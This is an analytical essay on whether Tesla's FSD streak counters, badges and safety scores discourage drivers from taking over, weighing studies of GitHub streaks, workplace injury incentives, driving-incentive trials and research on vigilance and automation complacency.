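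To know whether a reward saves lives, Tesla would need to measure how much the reward raises the automated share of miles and how much it changes the crash risk of each automated mile. Both measurements require comparing drivers who have the reward with similar drivers who don't. Tesla appears to have published neither measurement.

The dashboard includes a claim that resembles the second measurement. Collisions per mile fell on non-highway roads while mileage grew and drivers disengaged less, and Tesla concludes that FSD "is becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more". But Tesla also released a major new software version at the end of 2024, and better software could have hidden some loss of supervision. On highways the rate of major collisions rose by 17%, though this could easily be chance. The crash data also end in October 2025, before the usage statistics first appeared in the cars,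 so they can't show the effect of those statistics or the later streaks.

### The miles a reward adds

The calculation above assumes that the added miles are as safe as the old ones. Suppose instead that r is still 0.8 for the miles already driven on automation, but m for the 20 percentage points that the reward adds. Total risk is then 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2m, which is below the original 0.90 only if m is below 1. If m is 1.1, total risk rises to 0.92. The average over all automated miles would still be 0.89, so Tesla could truthfully report that FSD was 11% safer than manual driving even though the reward had caused more crashes.

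There is some reason to expect m to be worse than the average, because owners presumably turn FSD on first where they trust it most, which leaves the harder miles for later. The highway share of FSD miles in Tesla's data fell from 73% in early 2024 to 62% by October 2025. In 2024, FSD's major-collision rate on highways was less than half the manual rate, but on local roads it was 1.04 per million miles, compared with 1.02 for manual driving. The local FSD figure is based on only 14 crashes, so the true rate could have been well above or below the manual one.

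By 2025 FSD also had a clear advantage on local roads, where the extra miles could help Tesla's case. Crashes are much more common there than on highways, so at the 2025 rates, moving a million miles to FSD prevents about 0.4 major collisions on local roads and only 0.1 on highways. An owner whose day streak leads to more FSD on suburban streets may be doing more good than the average suggests. If the same streak leads the owner to use FSD in freezing fog, the average for suburban streets is a poor guide to the risk, because Tesla's data don't separate fog from clear weather.

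Tesla also wants owners to use FSD more because their driving provides data. In January 2026 Musk said the company needed about 10 billion miles of driving to make FSD safe without supervision, up from his earlier figure of 6 billion, according to Electrek. By this reasoning, more use now saves lives later by improving the software. By late April owners were driving 29 million miles a day on FSD. At that pace they would add 10 billion miles in under a year, and a reward that raised use by 1% would shorten that time by about three days. If the reward also discouraged takeovers, Tesla would get slightly more miles but fewer of the corrections that it asks drivers to explain.

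### What the numbers can teach

Another defence is that people supervise better when they know how the system performs. TeslaMagz's *Tesla begins releasing FSD v14.3.3* describes the streak figures as giving owners "a clearer sense of how the system is performing over time". This argument has some merit. The statistics Tesla announced in April apparently left out takeovers, whereas an owner whose count never gets past 40 miles can see that the car often needs help. A fleet average also can't show how well FSD handles one owner's commute.

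A statistic doesn't have to be a reward, however. A total of miles driven on FSD shows owners how much they use it, but doesn't reward them for reaching a particular figure or penalise them for taking over. Tessie's *Self-Driving tracking* describes a map that colours the parts of each trip where FSD was driving. The app sets no target, but if the colour stops at the same roundabout every morning, the owner knows to watch more closely there.

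A usage statistic becomes a reward when someone attaches a prize to it, as Lemonade does with miles and some employers do with tokens. A counter that resets is both information and a reward, as is Tesla's Safety Score, which Tesla says is meant to provide "transparency and feedback" and potentially cheaper insurance.

A streak is also a rather poor source of information, because each reset hides everything before it. If a car needs an intervention every 500 miles on average, at random, and the driver always provides it, the distance since the last intervention follows an exponential distribution. The counter will show between 13 and about 1,840 miles 95% of the time, so an owner could hardly tell from it whether the car was improving. If the screen instead showed the number of interventions in the last 5,000 miles, that number would usually fall between 4 and 17, or one every 290 to 1,250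 miles. This is still imprecise but far more useful, and a single takeover would change it only slightly. The reset mainly makes owners feel they have something to lose, and Tesla could tell them more about the car without it.

### Takeovers that make things worse

Taking over can itself be dangerous. In January 2025 Musk told investors that some drivers were switching to manual driving to check their messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them", and steering with their knees. He called this "significantly less safe" (Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced*). Drivers can also lose track of whether the system is on. Kyle Shanahan crashed when he reached for a phone, thinking it was on. Someone who brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. A streak gives drivers a reason to avoid all these risks.

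The takeover rule, by which a driver steps in when the expected loss from a failure exceeds the nuisance of taking over (p × L > c), can include this danger. If taking over has its own chance q of causing an equally bad crash, the driver should step in only when

p × L > c + q × L.

Someone who ignores q will take over too readily, and a streak worth q × L would correct the error. With the earlier L of 1,000 and a q of 1 in 10,000, q × L is 0.1. The streak in the earlier example was worth 2 to the driver, which is 20 times the amount needed. These numbers are illustrative, but nothing makes a streak's value match the danger of taking over. For example, the streak becomes more valuable as the driver gets closer to a badge, although tapping the brake is no riskier then.

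The drivers in Musk's example took over to escape the monitoring so they could look at their phones, not as a precaution. The counter resets in either case, so it can't discourage needless takeovers without also discouraging precautionary ones.

### Learning by using it a lot

Employers who push AI tools argue that people learn them through practice. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a 2025 memo that using AI well is a skill they learn by "using it a lot", according to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*. The memo also made AI use part of performance reviews and required everyone to share what they had learned. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, defends leaderboards on similar grounds, calling them "a supercheap way to learn about new and interesting ways of working" in The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their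 AI use*, a reprint of a New York Times column. This is presumably because the heaviest users may have found methods worth copying.

People struggle to learn where a tool fails without using it, and the same must be true of a car. A driver who has watched FSD take a particular junction fifty times knows more about how it handles that junction than one who has read the manual. But practice depends on how long a person pays attention, while usage leaderboards often count tokens. In the same column, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, says that a single agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. The columnist worked with a coding agent for four or five hours a day during a busy period and used only a few million. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight will therefore easily outrank one who reads everything the agent writes.

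People also have to notice failures in order to learn from them. A token count is the same whether the engineer caught the agent's mistakes or missed them, and an intervention-free streak is longer if the driver missed the car's mistakes. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* agrees that employees learn from successes and failures, but advises companies to be "judicious, not reflexive" about using AI, whereas Lütke called for reflexive use. Shopify told the columnist that token use is only one of its performance measures. Orosz acknowledges that not using AI heavily is becoming a career risk at large technology companies, "regardless of output quality". Whether the leaderboards have improved anyone's work is a separate, empirical question.

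### Game elements as a side issue

A sceptic could also accept that streaks do no good but doubt that they do much harm. Tesla's account of what makes FSD safe covers the system's performance, monitoring, limits, training and warnings, but doesn't mention badges. Fred Lambert blamed his complacency on how well the car drove. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, relies on FSD about 95% of the time, and TechSpot presents this as an example of how capable software changes behaviour, without mentioning streaks.

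A badge that appears a few times a year looks minor beside the fall in how often drivers have to step in. AMCI's drivers had to take over every 13 miles in 2024, while Lambert now goes a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. AMCI used a stricter standard, but even if that accounts for a factor of ten, drivers get about one-fifteenth as much practice at stepping in as they did two years ago. Unlike badges, driver monitoring works throughout every trip and can lock a driver out.

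But if monitoring matters so much, it has to be good, and Tesla has been relaxing it. The release that introduced the streak counter also reduced the alerts for looking away, although its notes promised better eye tracking. In December 2025, when an owner asked whether drivers could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Tesla has also asked European regulators to let FSD start manoeuvres while the car is warning an inattentive driver. It argues that this is rare, since a monitoring warning came shortly before only 2.5% of lane changes on FSD in North America, but that 2.5% amounted to 13 million lane changes in the two months Tesla studied.

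A streak can matter more to drivers as the car becomes more reliable. When a car needs help every 13 miles, drivers have no streak worth protecting. At one intervention every 2,000 miles, a driver can build a streak lasting months, and so has more to lose by stepping in, just when long experience suggests that the car will cope. Monitoring won't catch a driver who watches the road but waits a second too long to intervene because they want to preserve the streak.

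This defence, which treats streaks as a side issue with little effect on what drivers do, is also in tension with the claim that rewards save lives. That claim requires streaks to move many miles onto FSD. Someone could hold both views by arguing that a reward affects the decision to turn FSD on but not the decision to take over. Drivers turning FSD on in the driveway have time to think about a 60-day streak, but they often have to decide whether to take over within a second or two, when fear of a crash may drive out any thought of a badge. This argument is plausible for emergencies, but less so for the doubtful cases in which a streak matters most. When a closed lane is still several seconds ahead, for example, the driver isn't yet frightened and has time to glance at the counter.

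## Whether rewards change how people use and watch a machine

The counter's effect on that driver's behavior depends on how much people care about streaks and scores. Researchers have studied this in programmers, building workers and customers of a car insurer. Their results are only analogies, because none of these people were supervising Level 2 driver assistance.

The evidence mostly supports the common-sense view of which way a reward changes behavior, but that view predicts the size of the change poorly. On this view, people do more of whatever earns the reward and change little else. A streak for wearing a seatbelt should make them buckle up more often, and a streak for driving without a takeover should make them take over less.

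### What happened when GitHub removed its streaks

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Until May 19, 2016, each user's public profile showed their current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. Tesla now shows owners the same two figures for miles. GitHub removed both counters without warning, so developers couldn't adjust in advance. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from over 290 million contributions and compared the periods before and after the removal.

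Long streaks became much rarer after the counters were removed. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. But most developers barely responded. Streaks that began on a Monday averaged about 2.3 days both in the five weeks before the removal and in the five weeks after it. The counters apparently mattered to a small group with long streaks, and even those who had passed 200 days didn't change their behaviour immediately.

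Developers sometimes did minimal work to keep long streaks going. In streaks of at least 60 days, 36% of days had a single contribution in the year before the counter was removed, and 32% in the year after. Before the removal, the share was over 40% near the end of a long streak. Moldon and colleagues conclude that developers went out of their way to save their streaks. That is plausible, but the figures for the two years also describe different people, and those who kept up a 60-day streak without a counter may simply have had more work to do.

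Among developers who had a streak of 20 days or more, the weekend share of contributions fell only slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0%. The estimated immediate drop is about four times as large when the researchers compare one week on either side of the change as when they compare three weeks, so its size is doubtful.

The study has no control group, so other changes between early 2016 and early 2017 may have affected the result. Still, streaks fell sharply right after the counters were removed, which makes the removal the most likely cause. If removing a counter halves the number of very long streaks, adding one probably makes them more common, but this is an inference. For a car, the result applies best to the day streak. An owner could keep one going by using FSD for a mile on the way to the shops, much as a developer could make one small contribution before bed. Such a short drive would add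 very little monitoring.

The researchers also looked for social influence. Before the removal, 25.3% of developers who had reached a 32-day streak were connected to another who had, compared with only 11.2% a year later. They take this as evidence that developers had copied one another's streaks. But there were fewer such developers by then, and in both years the figure was nine or ten times what chance would produce. The earlier figure also seems to include streaks from any time, while the later one includes only streaks from the following year. Status may well matter to people who post their FSD streaks, but the GitHub data only weakly support this.

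Round numbers had a clearer effect. Over 1,600 of the developers had copied the template for a public challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up when the counters disappeared, and many of those who still reached 100 days stopped before day 105. Moldon and colleagues also cite research on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where users changed their behaviour as they got close to a badge and soon returned to old habits. Tesla's badges may have a similar effect, making a driver most reluctant to take over just before 1,000 miles and less reluctant just after.

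### Why an unbroken record matters

Experiments on consumers help explain why people would protect a usage metric. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of how people behaved after an app or other log highlighted either an intact or a broken streak, with three repetitions in a row counting as a streak. The studies had more than 4,000 participants in total (Barasch and Silverman, *Keeping consumer streaks alive*). People who saw an intact streak were more likely to do the activity again, regardless of what they had actually done. They had come to treat keeping the record as a goal in itself.

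According to the University of Delaware, the two researchers became interested in the subject when someone they knew stopped caring about an activity because he had forgotten to track it the week before. A company that designs a log can therefore influence behaviour by choosing what breaks a streak. Tesla, for example, could have counted miles driven without an inattention warning, which would have given a driver with the same history a different record to protect.

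Silverman and Barasch found that a broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for the break. A driver who breaks a streak by braking for a shadow has only themselves to blame, unlike one who has to take over at a security gate. Drivers who foresee that disappointment may hesitate to make precautionary takeovers that might prove needless. This is an inference, since Silverman and Barasch compared people after a streak had held or broken and did not put them in a situation where keeping it was dangerous.

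The effect was also weaker when people could repair a broken streak. Tesla drivers don't seem to be able to do this, because the counter resets before they can give a reason for taking over.

A streak may also affect how much help people think they need. Silverman, Barasch and Small (2023), in *Hot streak! Inferences and predictions about goal adherence*, found that after a streak, people were less likely to adopt costly tools for sticking to a goal. A driver might similarly see less need to watch the machine after 1,000 clean miles. But the participants were judging people's adherence to a goal rather than a machine's performance, so the finding only loosely supports the worry about false confidence.

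### Days without an injury

The closest older parallel to an intervention-free streak is the workplace count of days since the last injury, often rewarded with a bonus or a meal. Reporting an injury resets the count to zero, sometimes for a whole crew. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, calls such schemes rate-based because they reward a low rate of reported injuries. Behaviour-based schemes instead reward acts such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones.

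Several experts told GAO that rewards for low injury rates may lead workers to hide injuries, especially small ones, and that group rewards add pressure from colleagues. The BP refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Fear of reprisals is different from fear of losing a bonus, so the case doesn't show that the bonuses kept anyone from reporting.

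The measured evidence is weaker than the experts' opinions. GAO found only two studies that tested whether incentive schemes affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one covered rate-based rewards, and it surveyed nurses about their impressions of how often injuries were reported.

Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) reported a larger survey, of 1,020 apprentices, in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 24% of apprentices said that workers reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% on other sites. On sites that rewarded individuals for having no injuries, the figure was higher, at 56% compared with 45% on sites that did not.

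This result is evidence against a simple version of the view that what a reward measures determines its effect. On that view, rewards for having no injuries should have reduced reporting, but reporting was slightly more common at sites that offered them. One possible reason is that employers who offer rewards also do more about safety in other ways. Sites with rewards were more likely to have safety coaching, and reporting was also more common at sites with coaching. The survey recorded perceptions at one point in time, so it can't separate the effect of rewards from that of other safety measures.

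Individual workers describe the effect critics fear. One carpenter recalled the attitude on crews with a group bonus as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." According to ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported*, 27% of 135 surveyed plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters said they had left an injury unreported at some point. Fear of losing safety rewards was among the reasons, though most of these workers thought the injury was too small to report. The threshold model of takeovers similarly predicts that a streak affects doubtful cases most and has little effect on serious ones.

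A worker can keep an injury out of the count by not reporting it, so counting injuries mainly puts the accuracy of the record at risk. A car detects when the driver takes over, so the driver can keep the count down only by not taking over. Counting interventions could therefore change what happens on the road.

### Rewards for safer driving

Researchers have also tested streaks with drivers. Penn Medicine's *Small incentives drive lasting seatbelt habits, cut unbuckled trips by a third* (2025) describes a randomised trial with over 1,100 drivers of General Motors vehicles. Some could win a share of $125 each week by wearing a seatbelt on every drive longer than a tenth of a mile. They drove unbuckled 8.7% of the time, compared with 11.9% for drivers who had no reward or feedback. Others earned a ticket in a lottery for the full $125 by keeping the same weekly streak, and they drove unbuckled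 10.5% of the time. Since both groups had to do the same thing to qualify, the way a reward is paid can also affect behaviour.

The trial also rewarded some drivers for perfect streaks without touching a phone. This is closer to an intervention-free streak, since it rewards people for not doing something throughout the drive. These drivers used a handheld phone for 2 minutes 47 seconds per hour of driving, compared with 3 minutes 49 seconds in the control group. The 27% reduction was about the same as for seatbelts, but in this smaller sample it wasn't statistically significant, so the trial leaves open whether phone-free streaks work.

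The same research group had earlier run two trials with customers of the insurer Progressive, whose app detects phone use. In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,020 drivers to a control group or one of five programmes lasting seven weeks. Neither a weekly comparison with similar drivers nor a payment of up to $50 at the end had a significant effect on its own, but together they cut handheld use by about 15%. Paying the money weekly, and warning drivers each week that they could lose it, cut handheld use by 21%, and doubling the money didn't help further.

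The heaviest phone users in that trial didn't improve. The researchers suspected that a target of beating the average had discouraged them, so in the second trial they gave each driver a personal goal that gradually became harder. Ebert, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving*, tested these goals on 1,653 drivers who had been using a handheld phone for at least two minutes per hour of driving. Drivers began with 100 points and a silver medal. They gained 10 points for a week in which they met their goal and lost 10 if they got worse, and a weekly leaderboard ranked them against up to nine others with similar habits. Drivers lost some of their points for a bad week, whereas a single takeover wipes out the streak on Tesla's counter.

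This game reduced handheld use by 20.5% compared with education about the risks alone, and by 27.6% when the researchers added prize money. An earlier government report on the same trial put the reductions at 14% and 25% (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, in *Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving*). It also showed that total phone use didn't fall measurably, because drivers switched to hands-free. The researchers wanted drivers to switch, and had mailed them phone mounts to make it easier. This result is the clearest support for the view that people respond to what is counted, since the only kind of phone use that fell was the kind the game counted.

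A fourth trial shows that tracking and rewarding a behaviour doesn't always improve it. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, gave drivers weekly feedback on speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and phone use, with up to $100 for safe driving overall. All four counted towards the payment, but drivers improved only on the first three, perhaps because it is harder to ignore a message than to ease off the accelerator.

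Of the measures in these trials, hard braking is the most like a takeover, because a driver may need to do it to avoid a crash. Drivers can reduce it by leaving more room in front, or by failing to brake hard when they should. Speeding also fell in this trial, which suggests that people mostly drove more gently. But an insurer that sees only the count of hard braking can't tell a careful driver from one who brakes too late, and a streak is ambiguous in the same way.

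### Whether the gains last

The trials had different results after the rewards stopped. *To get drivers to put down their phones, make it a game* (Otto, 2024) reports the figures for the second Progressive trial after the game ended.

| Trial | What earned the reward | Change while it ran | Change after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | Using a handheld phone less than similar drivers | 15% to 21% less handheld use | No significant difference |
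| Ebert and colleagues, 2024 | Meeting a personal goal and ranking high in a small group | 20.5% less handheld use, or 27.6% with prize money | 16% less, or 28% with prize money, for up to 65 days |
| Penn Medicine | A perfect week of seatbelt use, for a share of $125 | 26% less unbuckled driving | 33% less over five weeks |
| Ebert and colleagues, 2025 | Safe driving overall | 11% to 13% less speeding, 16% to 21% less hard braking | Improvements lasted through six weeks |

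Buckling up is a simple habit, and ten weeks of practice may have been enough to establish it. The second phone trial also ran for ten weeks and offered drivers a mount, which gave them something else to do with the phone. The first was shorter and offered no mount. By the second trial, phone use had also begun to affect what these customers paid for insurance, so drivers still had a financial reason to limit it after the game stopped. The control group had the same reason, so the discount can't explain the whole gap between the groups, but it may have helped drivers keep up a habit they had already formed.

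The game may not have caused the lasting part of the effect. While it ran, drivers in the game did better than those who got only the mount, a pledge and weekly tips, according to the government report. In the weeks afterwards, Ebert and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between the two groups.

*Information, assessment, or decision*, a driving simulator study, describes how behaviour usually improves while incentives are present and regresses afterwards. The GitHub result fits this pattern, since long streaks became rarer after the site removed its counters. If a streak counter in a car has made some drivers slower to take over, removing it might undo much of the harm. But a driver who has spent months learning not to take over when in doubt may keep that habit, as the seatbelt users kept theirs.

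### Scores that people can satisfy without watching

An attention reward works only if the measure behind it tracks attention. Tesla's first Safety Score came fairly close for drivers using its automation. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving* lists the five factors in the original version of 2021. Four of them were collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning and following too closely. The fifth was forced disengagement of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, for ignoring warnings. Tesla combined the factors into a predicted number of collisions per million miles, P, and converted it into a score:

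score = 115.38 − 22.53 × P.

A driver with a predicted 0.68 collisions per million miles scored 100, and each additional predicted collision lowered the score by about 22.5 points. The score rewarded safe behavior, and one factor penalized poor supervision. The current formula gives every FSD mile a full 100, so it also rewards use, as Tesla's insurance discount does. If Tesla averages the score by distance, an owner whose own driving earns 80 can raise it to 90 by using FSD for half the miles, without becoming any more careful.

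People can also raise a score by changing what the system records. In the first Progressive trial, participants could relabel a trip if the app recorded them as the driver when they were a passenger. Because drivers could falsely relabel trips to hide their phone use and earn more, Delgado and colleagues repeated the analysis using the app's original labels. The same three programmes still had significant effects, so this kind of cheating can't have produced the main result.

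Drivers can also cover the cabin camera or switch off the automation, as some Tesla owners have done. Rewarding clean monitoring records would give them another reason to do so.

Airport security has a more direct test of attention. Software inserts a false image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals that the threat was fictional after the screener has decided. These images are similar to seeded errors, except that the fault is in the bag rather than in a machine's work. Supervisors can use them to measure how often a screener catches a threat, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would, which might be never.

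A score based on such images has to count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags contain a false image. A screener who flags every bag catches all 20, and on catches alone would beat a careful colleague who catches 16 and stops only 30 harmless bags. The score also needs many images. With only 20, a screener who catches 80% of threats in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%, so a weekly leaderboard would mostly reflect luck.

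### Games during the drive

Some researchers have used games to keep drivers alert instead of rewarding them afterwards. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier simulator experiments. In one, challenges and a score for controlling speed relieved boredom. In the other, trivia questions linked to the drive delayed fatigue, as did having a co-driver. Neither result shows that a streak would help, because a streak gives drivers nothing new to do, such as answering a question that gives them a reason to look at the road.

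Cockram and colleagues tested whether conversation could help keep people alert in a Level 3 car, which drives itself under set conditions and asks the person to take over when necessary. Forty people each spent 50 minutes in the car on a closed track. For 25 of them, a voice assistant started a two-minute conversation near the end, with questions such as what they could see around them. The researchers concluded that the conversation helped to support alertness. They relied on drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness, along with video and interviews, so the study is better evidence about how awake drivers felt than about whether they would catch the car's mistakes.

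In another experiment they describe, takeovers themselves improved when drivers had a simple voice assistant with recorded messages during a 30-minute automated drive. In a follow-up, drivers with the assistant were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. The assistant gave hazard alerts as well as conversation, so part of the benefit may have come from telling drivers what to look for.

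A game can also distract drivers from the road. *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents*, a review, recommends giving feedback after the drive for this reason, and notes a lack of evidence from real roads. The second Progressive trial similarly sent scores by text and email on Monday evenings. Tesla instead shows its counter and celebrations during the drive.

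A driver who glances at the counter for one second at 60 mph travels 88 feet. This adds little risk if it happens once an hour, and it is much less serious than reading a text. Reading a text takes about five seconds and raises crash risk ninefold, according to the research behind the phone trials. The counter's effect on the decision to take over probably matters more than the time spent looking at it. A full-screen animation is harder to ignore, and Tesla could easily delay it until the car is in Park.

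### How far the results carry over to supervision

The seatbelt trial was randomised, took place in real cars and rewarded an actual streak, but it applies poorly to takeovers. A driver buckles up once, before anything has happened, and keeping the streak is always the safe choice. The phone-free streak is a better match because the driver has to keep holding back. But ignoring a message only means missing some entertainment, while not braking means enduring fear, so a streak should influence drivers less in an obvious emergency.

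Tesla's confetti has no monetary value, whereas most of the successful driving programmes paid people, and drivers in the one successful game without prize money could still lower their insurance premiums. GitHub's counters didn't pay anyone either, though developers could hope that an employer would look at their profiles, and the counters still kept some people working for months without a day off. Confetti might similarly motivate owners who post their streaks, but have very little effect on everyone else.

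The evidence on attention rewards is also incomplete. The insurance trials measured phone use, speed and braking, but none tested whether drivers noticed more hazards. A driver who has put down the phone can watch the road but may still miss the automation's errors. Rewarding drivers for noticing those errors would require a measure that these trials didn't have.

The phone trials give a rough idea of how much a moderately successful reward can change behavior. Suppose an intervention-free counter cut takeovers in doubtful situations by a fifth, about as much as the phone game did without prize money. A driver who used to intervene five times in 1,000 miles would intervene four times, so the average distance between interventions would rise from 200 miles to 250. That is well short of the 500 miles in the earlier example of how a counter could distort Tesla's data.

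An average can hide a much stronger effect on a few people, as it did with GitHub streaks. If streaks halve takeovers among 5% of drivers and don't affect the rest, takeovers across the fleet fall by only 2.5%. Tesla could easily mistake a change that small for a slight improvement in the software. Researchers would have to track drivers with long streaks separately to detect the effect.

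## Whether drivers' attention falls with use, and whether monitoring restores it

Drivers can keep a day streak going or earn cheaper insurance just by driving more with the automation on, without tolerating any mistakes by the car. Whether such rewards weaken supervision depends on whether people watch less carefully the more they use a system, and whether driver monitoring restores their attention. Researchers have measured attention directly in Level 2 cars, but none of those cars had a streak counter, so applying the results to usage rewards is an inference.

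### From radar screens to autopilots

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch for rare signals. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps, and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, and they took longer to respond. This was the first laboratory demonstration of the vigilance decrement. Shorter watches, breaks, feedback on performance and a telephone call in the middle of the watch all helped, as did amphetamines for a while.

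Mackworth measured a decline in attention within a single session, so the decline matters most on long drives and would have little time to develop on short ones, even if a driver made ten extra trips to the shops. On a motorway, a takeover might restore the driver's attention as the telephone call did for Mackworth's volunteers, and a driver who avoids takeovers to protect a streak would lose that break. The analogy is loose because the volunteers had a signal to catch every few minutes, whereas Fred Lambert estimated that an FSD driver waits 30 to 40 hours for a critical intervention.

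In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Their participants supervised an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently and the difference between the groups disappeared. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having something else to pay attention to, as a driver with a phone in reach does. Mackworth's volunteers had only one task and still got worse, probably because a double step was so easy to miss.

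Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with varying reliability, not high with low reliability. But there are good reasons to expect a more reliable car to be harder to supervise. Each look at the road is less likely to reveal a problem, and the driver has fewer recent failures to remember. Some relaxation is reasonable, because a driver who checks a little less once the car fails half as often may still be checking enough.

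Better software can also leave drivers safer than before even if they pay less attention. If the car's failures have become 15 times rarer since 2024, a rough figure that allows for AMCI Testing's stricter standard, a driver who missed 5% of them then could miss 75% now and still miss the same number per mile. The danger would be no greater, assuming the remaining failures are no more serious. A streak counter doesn't improve the software, so if it makes drivers less attentive, it brings no safety gain to offset the loss.

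### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body funded by US insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to lend 29 Boston-area volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used video to measure how much of their highway driving the volunteers spent handling phones, food, the car's controls and similar things.

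Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which let the steering work in more places, and group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. The table shows the percentage of time each group spent on distracting activities.

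| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist in each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

In groups A and B, drivers' distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled in the second half of the month. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, and this barely changed.

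The increase in the first two groups is estimated from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in the last two weeks, and were distracted for about nine of those minutes. Their odds of distraction rose by a factor of 4.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 15.8. Group A's interval runs from slightly below 1 to 11.2, so it includes the possibility of no increase.

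IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but this is true only for the second half of the month. In the first half, groups A and B were distracted about half as much with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand. Weighted by hours, their distraction rate for the whole month comes to about 11% with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% by hand for group A and 12% for group B.

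Group C provides the best evidence of a large effect. Its drivers accounted for over four-fifths of all the hours on Pilot Assist, and they were about twice as distracted with the system as without it. But they also differed from the other groups in ways unrelated to the software. The researchers had recruited them for their highway mileage and emphasized the system's benefits in their training, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limitations. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that frequent highway drivers may relax with the system almost immediately because it performs well on highways.

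IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) found earlier that drivers relax over a month, but it adds no independent support because its ten Volvo drivers later became group A. IIHS recoded the video after finding errors, and the corrected increase in distraction was larger than the one it first announced.

Some evidence also points the other way. Reagan and colleagues cite road tests in which drivers still had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, even after six weeks to get used to it. Over those weeks, their workload with the automation fell only on the simpler of two highways. Drivers working hard to supervise the car presumably aren't bored, though they may tire sooner.

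### What Autopilot drivers learned from the reminders

The month-long study by Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings. At that time the car monitored attention only by detecting force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light on the screen. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

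By the fourth week, drivers triggered 26% more first reminders per mile than in the first week (one about every 3 miles instead of every 3.8), but 64% fewer escalated warnings. The researchers conclude that drivers had learned when the warnings came and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. In the time around the reminders, the share spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9.

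The decline in attention seems smaller on a closer look at the numbers. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel before about half of the first reminders, so a reminder is poor evidence of inattention. Reminders became more frequent, but they also got shorter as drivers responded sooner. The total time in first reminders (frequency multiplied by length) therefore rose only 13%, from about 15 minutes per 1,000 miles in week one to 17 in week four. Around a reminder, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the display fell by 8, so their eyes were on the road almost as much as before.

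The reminders themselves drew drivers' eyes away from the road, mostly to the screen. Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a first reminder and 56% of the time while it was showing. An audible reminder would have let them keep their eyes on the road.

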